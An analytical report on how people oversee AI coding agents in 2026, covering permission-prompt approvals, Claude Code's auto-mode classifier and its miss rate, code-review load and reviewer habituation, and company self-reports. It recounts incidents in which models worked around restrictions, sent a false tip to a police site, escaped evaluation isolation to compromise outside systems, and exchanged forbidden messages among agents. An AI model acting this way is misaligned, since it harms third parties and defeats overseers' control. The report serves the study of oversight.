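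According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), Anthropic's own engineers also intervened less, with interventions falling from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. That could be a sensible response to a better tool, but without the starting success rate, we can't tell whether interventions fell faster than failures. Failures would have fallen by a quarter if the success rate rose from 20% to 40%, or by two-thirds if it rose from 40% to 80%, compared with a two-fifths drop in interventions.

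### The end of most permission prompts

When Claude Code asks for permission, users nearly always give it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%, and an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put it at 93%. Users reject plans more often, turning down 39% of those the agent presents.

Many users have also set up their tools to show fewer permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python,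 so the agent has to ask about very little.

Many users may well approve prompts by reflex, and Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that they do, but the rate alone doesn't establish it. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, and a user who refuses 3% could be catching every dangerous command or none. Finding out requires commands already known to be dangerous, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. The 39% rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous, because people reject plans when they change their minds or prefer another design, as well as when they find a fault. Still, someone who rejects two plans in five is probably reading them.

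On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that from August 14, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in what it calls auto mode. On October 22, it added that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, and Anthropic promised them notice before changing their default. Anyone can switch back to manual approval.

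In auto mode, the agent can read and search files and edit those inside the project without further checks. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool returns to manual approval.

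In its earlier article, Anthropic reports testing the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The classifier missed 17% of these cases, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic calls the result an improvement for people who had bypassed all checks and "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The classifier in those tests was a Claude model, so it may have been prone to some of the same errors as the agent.

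Records from real use favour the classifier over manual approval. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The sample also excludes any harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

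### Erosion, or a move from actions to plans?

People clearly review a smaller share of single actions than they used to, and the new default reduces that share much further. This would be a loss of oversight if people did nothing with the attention they saved. If they used it to review plans, the change would be closer to the shift that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, from approving actions to setting goals and limits. The high rejection rate for plans fits the second account, but a single rate can't confirm it. Evidence that attention had shifted to plans would be users examining more of them, or examining them more thoroughly, after the prompts disappear.

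Plans also leave out much of what an agent ends up doing. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user told the agent to cancel a job, and it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A user asked to approve the plan "cancel the job" or "upload the report" would have had no reason to object.

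Both accounts are therefore partly right. People still seem to have a real say in what the agent sets out to do, but they have largely handed supervision of how it does the work to another model. Their safeguard there is now the ability to interrupt, which works only when someone is watching. The supervising model may well catch more problems in routine commands than users who approved almost everything. But handing over supervision could be a real loss for a production system whose engineers used to read each command.

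### A company that doubled its output

Code review happens after the agent has finished its work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed company record, from a mid-sized business-software firm with several hundred engineers. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

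Developers started using AI in different months, which gave the researchers a way to separate its effect from everything else happening at the firm. They compared each developer's output before and after she started, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. In its stricter form, their model is

log(y) = α + β·A + m

For a given developer and month, y is the number of pull requests she opened, α is her usual level, A is 1 if she used AI that month and 0 if not, and m accounts for anything that affected everyone that month, such as a holiday or the target itself. β is the effect of AI, and the estimate of 0.20 means about 22% more pull requests, averaged over new and experienced users.

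That average covers a period of steady growth. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The firm's overall increase, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3, also includes the effects of changes that affected everyone. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave smaller estimates, one of which could be due to chance.

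The firm's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review soon after the target was announced.

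The table converts these percentages into numbers of changes, which give a different picture. It starts from 100 pull requests in the earlier period and applies the firm's growth in volume, assuming for simplicity that all the figures cover the same dates.

| What people did with the change | Earlier period | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
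| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People at the firm commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, so they had not stopped reviewing carefully. But they could not keep up with the volume, and the number of changes that no colleague looked at grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like the capacity limit described in *Flow-by-Flow* than like reviewers losing interest, although a reviewer who was saving effort could produce the same record.

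The decline doesn't seem to be explained by how much reviewers trust AI code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The share getting a human review fell for pull requests with and without the AI label, though by the end of the period about 90% of the firm's pull requests carried it.

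Among merged changes on which a person had commented, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the growth in volume, 114 hours at the worst point and still about 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all changes recovered because more of them were merged without human comments. Late in the study, the firm began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Automated reviewers did not free enough human time to restore the earlier pace. Newman and colleagues also found in their survey that using AI for review did not remove reviewers' difficulty with volume.

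### What the firm's revert rates can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble. If less thorough review had let through much more bad code, reverts should have become more common. Instead, they made up a slightly smaller share of the firm's pull requests than before, and individual developers' revert shares did not rise after they adopted AI. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Bug fixes followed these changes more often, but new features did too, by almost the same margin. They conclude that the firm had no sudden drop in quality but that a slower decline remains possible.

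That conclusion seems right but modest. If the share of changes reverted stays level while volume triples, the number of reverts also roughly triples. The share can also stay level while review gets much worse. For example, if a better agent halves the share of faulty changes from 5% to 2.5%, reviewers could go from catching 60% of them to catching 20%, and 2% of all changes would still go out with a fault.

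Reverts also reflect only the faults that someone notices and chooses to undo. A developer with an agent may find it easier to write a fix than to revert the original change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, while those for new features grew 2.1 times. The data don't show whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones, and AI tools may write clearer pull request titles, which would make fixes easier to count.

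Some damage would never lead to a revert. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes other research in which an initial gain in development speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity. Complex code can work when it is merged but be harder to change later. To see whether its reviewers still catch faults, the firm would need to plant known errors or have specialists re-examine a random sample of merged changes.

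The firm is also unusual in that it paid for AI tools without limits, had many new repositories and had publicly committed to a numerical target. He and his colleagues treat their productivity results as an upper bound for the industry. The same conditions probably put unusually strong pressure on reviewers.

### Reviews of agent code on GitHub

The evidence is more mixed for public projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. In a sample of 2,860 projects that had received both agent and human pull requests, the average project merged 34.5% of its agent pull requests without any human review, compared with 30.5% of its human ones. Pooled across all these projects, the unreviewed share of merged agent pull requests fell from over half in May 2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the stable human rate of about 14%. The per-project averages are higher because they give small projects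 the same weight as large ones and include the early months.

The median time to merge agent work also grew, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, while the median for human work rose from about five hours to eight. If maintainers were steadily giving up on review, the unreviewed share should have risen and these times should have fallen.

Human review of agent pull requests is less independent than review of human ones. In the average project, the author was the only person who took part in reviewing 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones. Someone other than the author took part in 25.4% of agent pull requests and 48.0% of human ones. Most of the human review of agent work therefore comes from the person who opened the pull request, often the same person who asked for the work.

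*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined who comments on agent pull requests, using 33,596 of them from repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. No review was recorded for 61.4%, about 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 15.9% had visible human participation. When the researchers narrowed the sample to repositories that also had human pull requests, the difference in human participation nearly disappeared, with people visibly taking part in 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones.

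The content of human comments still differed. On agent pull requests, 26% were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Giving such instructions is a form of supervision, but it doesn't show that the commenter has evaluated the rest of the change. Counting all the remaining comments as evaluation would also overstate it, because Duma and colleagues put detailed criticism in the same category as a brief "thanks" or "lgtm" (looks good to me).

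Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged agent pull requests by hand, all from repositories with at least 500 stars. They excluded pull requests without any human comments. In 79.1%, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for revisions or added code. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer changed the code directly. The evidence was unclear in the remaining 5.5%.

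A merge without revisions can mean that the change was good or that nobody examined it closely. The pattern depended heavily on the tool. Reviewers had a visible part in 29 of 49 merged changes from GitHub's Copilot but only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Differences in code quality are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Peralta and colleagues point to habits in the repositories where each agent works. A developer may also correct an agent in a private session and open the pull request only when she is satisfied, which would leave no feedback on GitHub.

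Other evidence suggests that reviewers work harder on agent code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. This applies only to changes that people reviewed, so a project could well examine some agent changes more thoroughly than human ones and let others through unreviewed.

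### Why the figures differ

The measured rate of human involvement depends heavily on which repositories are included. Duma and colleagues' figure for visible human involvement nearly doubles, from 15.9% to 30.1%, when they restrict the same data to repositories that also have human pull requests for comparison. A popular library with several maintainers has very different reasons to review code than a one-person project full of experiments. Duma and colleagues also count all pull requests, while the per-project figures above cover only merged ones.

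Review that leaves no trace matters at least as much. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they cannot tell from the record whether someone read it without commenting. At He and colleagues' firm, the same rule would have put human coverage in April 2026 at 21% rather than 68%. Bloomberg requires a human to review the minor code improvements proposed by its agent Pomona before they are merged, yet *Pomona* (2026) reports that 25 of the 32 accepted pull requests had no comments beyond that mandatory review, so a lack of comments did not mean a lack of review. Most of the agent's proposals fixed violations of style and quality rules, so a brief look may have been enough.

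A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may not have read it at all. The true level of checking therefore lies somewhere between the count that includes these approvals and the count that leaves them out, and comment records can't narrow that range much.

The share of agent changes that get independent human review depends on who counts as the author. Farrag (2026) notes in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent pull requests are opened under the account of a developer who often works in the repository. When such a developer requests a change from an agent, reads it and merges it, she is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but she has approved her own work if the agent counts as a tool. In the 2,860 projects, a human other than the author reviewed 48.0% of human changes. For agent changes, the figure is up to 65.5% if the agent counts as the author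 and 25.4% if the developer does.

The second definition is usually better for oversight, because people have difficulty noticing mistakes in their own requests.

| Sample | What counts as human review | Agent changes reviewed | Human changes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,860 public projects, average per project | Any person takes part, including the author | 65.5% | 69.5% |
| The same projects | Someone other than the author takes part | 25.4% | 48.0% |
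| Duma and colleagues, all popular repositories | A person leaves a comment | 15.9% | Not compared |
| Duma and colleagues, repositories with both kinds | A person leaves a comment | 30.1% | 30.8% |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies a stricter test to open-source projects for AI research, counting only formal reviews by someone other than the author. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI met this test, the same as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very productive people accounted for it. Among people running fleets of agents, the rate of independent review was below 30%.

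On GitHub, a typical contributor who uses an agent still gets about as much independent review as one who doesn't, but people who direct many agents get the least. This may be the most informative GitHub result for predicting what happens as delegation grows, because more engineers are likely to direct many agents if agents keep getting better and cheaper. Those engineers may not be reviewed as little as the people who work this way today, some of whom may run their own projects and have no colleagues to ask.

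### Do reviewers become more lenient?

The share of agent pull requests that people review can hold steady while the reviews become easier to pass. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes became half as common. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient across the board.

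Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that justified trust alone would lead reviewers to approve more but inspect just as closely.

That argument is weaker than it looks. A reviewer who finds fewer problems has fewer comments to write, even if she reads every line. Reviewers also usually have less to say when they approve a change than when they send it back, so the two measures would be correlated anyway. And in Lijo's model of review as a search, a reviewer with accurate beliefs should spend less time on a more reliable agent, so justified trust would also reduce inspection.

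Yu and colleagues also report that approval tracked a reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, which suggests that better agents are not the whole explanation. Experience can make reviewers less careful, but it can also improve the agent's work, because people learn which tasks to give it and how to describe them. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality over time, so the data could mean that reviewers are catching a smaller share of errors or that there are fewer errors to catch.

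In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 agent pull requests meant to make software run faster and re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine showed no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the software behaved on inputs that the project's tests did not cover.

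Maintainers accepted about a third of these fixes when the agent had little past success in the repository, and 70% when it had a good record. The content of the fix, its tests and its measurements made no detectable difference. This is consistent with reviewers judging the agent's reputation more than the change itself. A good record is useful information, but reviewers can't tell from it which particular fix is bad. The sample is small. Speed is also hard to judge by reading code, so reviewers may do better with ordinary bugs.

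Four of these studies (Duma et al., Peralta et al., Yu et al. and Qi et al.) use versions of AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests. Because they cover some of the same projects, their agreement is not fully independent, and an error in how AIDev identifies agents would affect all four.

### From code to releases

All these records count pull requests, but users receive only the software that is released. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how AI coding tools affect each stage of production. They found that coding activity rose by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). *The Customer Is the Builder* adds that they found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use.

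At the top of that range, each release would have about twice as much coding activity behind it as before. People may be discarding much of the extra work before release, in which case later checks may be working, or they may be releasing it in larger batches, which gives whoever approves a release more to understand each time. Counts of activity and releases are consistent with both. At the firm in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, so code review there stopped little of the additional work.

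The same missed error does less harm in an application with few users than in a payment system, so the number of missed errors could grow much faster than the damage they cause. Reviewers could therefore concentrate on widely used code, if they know which changes will end up in it.

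## What AI companies report about their own engineering

AI companies use their own coding agents heavily and have records that aren't available on GitHub, such as which tasks an agent finished without help. Because the companies choose which of those records to publish, figures that make a company look good deserve more doubt than figures that make it look bad. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have between them published both kinds.

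### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, double the 23% that OpenAI estimated for March. The share that failed or needed help fell from 77% to 54%. But if researchers now delegate over 43% more of these tasks than they did in March, they have more failures and requests for help to deal with.

Delegation has probably grown by more than that. In an earlier account in September, OpenAI put the median researcher's use of agents at over $600 a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. The November figure was $2,400. Longer tasks cost more, so spending doesn't track the number of tasks exactly, but a fourfold rise in a few months is hard to explain by task length alone. The heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). On GitHub, the people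 who direct many agents get the least independent review. OpenAI hasn't shown whether the same is true of its own heaviest users.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, they had done less work than people. A researcher watching agents all day would have had to follow about three at once. Reading the results afterwards would be quicker, but she would see only what the agents produced.

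The 79% success rate for monitoring training runs matters more than most of OpenAI's figures because monitoring is a form of oversight, but it doesn't measure how often the agents catch faults. If 80 of every 100 runs were healthy, an agent that never raised an alarm would be right about those 80 and miss every fault. Judging the agents as monitors would require their success rate on the faulty runs alone.

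OpenAI's method of measuring success has a related problem. An AI classifier judged the outcomes for its September figures, and OpenAI left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. Those sessions may well include the work that is hardest to check, such as a design whose weakness appears only months later. OpenAI also has a stake in the trend, because it publicly promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and then announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. The 25% success rate for writing the code that serves models to users is more persuasive, because a company promoting its agents gains little from publishing it.

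### The decisions people keep

According to the September account, people at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Over the preceding six months, they also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At Anthropic, by contrast, engineers' interventions per session were falling in late 2025.

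To see what researchers delegate, OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The amount of text grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This weakly supports the claim that people keep the big decisions. Planning would be a small share of the text whoever did it, because a decision to drop a line of research takes a sentence, while the code for one experiment can take thousands of lines.

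Analysis may matter more than planning for human oversight. Suppose a research lead chooses between two ideas using experiments that agents ran and summarised. She has formal authority over the choice, but the agents have much of the information. If a summary omits a failed run, she may pick the wrong idea even if she never approves faulty code. OpenAI's figures on who makes decisions don't cover who supplied the evidence for them.

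Researchers also ask one another for help less often. In 2026, attendance dropped at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel declined too. OpenAI presents this as the removal of a bottleneck, which it probably is. But a colleague helping with one problem could also notice that the experiment was badly designed. That informal, independent check is lost when the agent fixes the problem instead.

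### What "approved by engineers" leaves out

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it (Kainan and Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*). A year earlier, Microsoft's Satya Nadella had given a figure of 20% to 30% for some of his company's repositories. Kainan and Hershman warn that the Google and Microsoft figures are different measurements.

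The share of new code generated by AI is also a poor measure of how much AI code engineers have to approve. If Google's total output of new code stayed the same as the share rose from 50% to 75%, the amount of AI code grew by half. If its engineers kept writing as much by hand as before, total output doubled and the amount of AI code tripled.

The word "approved" would also cover pull requests approved without comment, which made up nearly half of the total in April 2026 at the firm that He and colleagues studied. Readers can't tell from it whether the approver had also asked for the code, how many changes engineers sent back, or how many faults turned up later. Google sells AI models and coding tools, so reporting a high share of AI-written code advertises its products, and mentioning engineers reassures buyers.

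Better records could settle some of this. Kainan and Hershman point out that a commit, the saved record of a code change, doesn't identify the agent session, model or tools behind it, or show whether a person reviewed it. They propose a signed record that links each commit to the sessions that produced it and names an accountable owner and, optionally, any human reviewers. They work for JFrog, a software company with a commercial interest in such records, and they report no results from using their design. They acknowledge that a signature proves only that nobody has altered the record, not that its contents are true or complete.

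### Can outsiders check the company?

The most thorough outside look at an AI company's engineering this year is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

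METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that judgment substantially uncertain. The assessment concerns speed, so it can't show whether Anthropic's engineers catch their agents' mistakes. Speed still affects oversight, because when models improve faster, what reviewers have learned about one model's errors goes out of date sooner.

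The assessment is better evidence on whether an outsider can test a company's claims about itself. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

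The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration, and the company judges for itself whether it has crossed them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

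An outsider with access can find weaknesses in a company's account, but the public can't easily check the outsider's findings. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. But, as Brinsa notes, it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

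Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a description of what speeds up research would help a competitor. But the same redactions could hide a weak inference just as well as a trade secret. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR scores high on independence, but it saw only what the company agreed to show and had no power to stop anything. Its findings on the August report appeared about three months after the report, while the company's models kept improving.

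### How long errors went unnoticed

In October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, the company wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations.

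One case gives a rough idea of how long detection and reporting can take. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) covered the case. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Those two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell anyone, so the company may have known about it for part of that period.

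Two months may still underestimate how long such errors last, because a company can report only the incidents it has found. The false tip also went to someone outside the company who could object, whereas a poor design choice in an internal codebase might go unnoticed for much longer because no outsider receives it.

The basic facts are more credible than Anthropic's assessment of harm, because the company had an interest in describing the impact as minimal, while disclosing the cases counts against its reputation for careful supervision. It did also have some interest in disclosing them before anyone else did.

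### Stopping a system and knowing when to stop it

In a more serious incident at OpenAI the same month, models that were supposed to stay isolated during internal cybersecurity evaluations compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they weren't supposed to share. No team of people could have followed that many conversations in real time.

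On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service on which training ran, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. These steps disrupted OpenAI's own work, and they are better evidence of a real power to stop than any written policy.

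OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a running model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI now trains models without internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and that a separate mechanism halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom also lists Control Room, a tool announced on November 9 for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

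The time for which a fault can do damage has three parts:

total time = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

The 35-second limit covers only the time between the order to halt an agent and the halt itself. An agent that corrupts one customer record a minute would damage about 86,000 records if nobody noticed for 60 days, but at most one more after someone ordered a halt. The halt time and the 60-day delay come from different companies, but the comparison shows that noticing problems sooner would help most.

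Automatic triggers shorten the first two parts because no person has to notice or decide. They suit events a machine can recognise, such as a connection to the internet. They can't do much about an agent that stays within its limits but chooses a bad database design, because nobody can describe every bad design in advance. For most engineering decisions, knowing when to stop still requires a person or system that can tell good work from bad.

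Staged reviews bring in that judgment at a few important moments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. This approach fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will move from approving single actions to setting limits. It also makes oversight depend heavily on each review. If agents wrote the code, ran the tests and analysed the results, the reviewers may be judging a case based largely on the work they are meant to check.

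Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct sets rules for the models themselves and ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second rule could help engineers know when to step in, because they would see a failed task but might never see a workaround. Anthropic's incidents were mostly of the kind this rule would forbid. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to promise human control, which appeals to the businesses that buy its products.

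Even a well-timed restriction on a model may leave people with just as much to oversee. In August, early signs of dangerous hacking ability led OpenAI to restrict its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that computing power will naturally shift to other uses when new controls are introduced. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company disclosed this while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

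## What engineers say about how they delegate and check

Logs record that an engineer approved a command or merged a change, but not why she did it or how much of it she understood. Surveys and interviews can provide some of that information. They are good evidence of engineers' intentions and reasons, and of how heavy the work feels. They can't be used to measure what share of faults engineers catch, because an engineer can't report the faults she missed.

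### The work of supervising an agent

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft. Much of the supervision happened before the agent wrote anything. Developers set limits, such as what the agent must never delete, and then drafted a plan with it, often splitting the task into pieces small enough to test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make one technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later.

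Once the agent was running, these developers rarely watched it. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in online discussions and in their own observations of developers. In the first 30 Reddit threads, they tagged 366 passages about reviewing finished work and only 73 about monitoring an agent as it ran. One developer they observed said he did other work or watched YouTube while the agent ran. By contrast, 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, though that could include developers who only glanced at it occasionally. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their interviewees skipped monitoring because they delegated small, quick tasks, so people with longer tasks may watch more.

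Developers took shortcuts when reviewing the finished work. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge its work. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he told the interviewer. His review would count as complete on a measure of how much code was reviewed, but he could mainly judge whether the feature worked.

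Passing tests are weak evidence if the agent also wrote the tests. In the double-payment example, an agent might assume that the second press always comes within a second of the first and build that assumption into its test. The test would then pass while slower double payments still went through. Several interviewees knew that the shortcut depends on the quality of the tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair, but the habits can still let faults through.

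*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) gives a more reassuring account, based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers. It concludes that professionals don't "vibe code", that is, describe what they want and accept the result without reading the code. The two accounts are compatible, because a developer can plan closely and read the code yet pay little attention to the commands an agent ran along the way.

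### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about both code and actions in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media and referrals, and through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, discarding 251 because respondents finished implausibly fast and others because they were duplicates, incomplete or failed attention checks. The loss of almost two-thirds of the submissions is a reason to be cautious about online surveys that pay respondents, although the main results pointed the same way in both recruitment channels.

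| Developers | Often approved at least one type of agent action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code | 61% |
| Reviewed code less thoroughly | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 70% |
| Reported knowing of none | 43% |

The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, so knowing that someone reads code carefully is not much help in predicting how she handles permission prompts. Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If people's habits for each type were unrelated, about 81% of developers would have named at least one type, even if the share were only 21% for all seven. Only 64% did, so these approvals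 are concentrated among the same people.

It is less clear why people who knew of incidents approved more actions without close review. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so the reason is probably not just that heavy users hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Perhaps developers who approve freely are more likely to have had an incident of their own. Knowing about the danger was evidently not enough to make people check. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also approved without close review more often than others, for six of the seven types of action.

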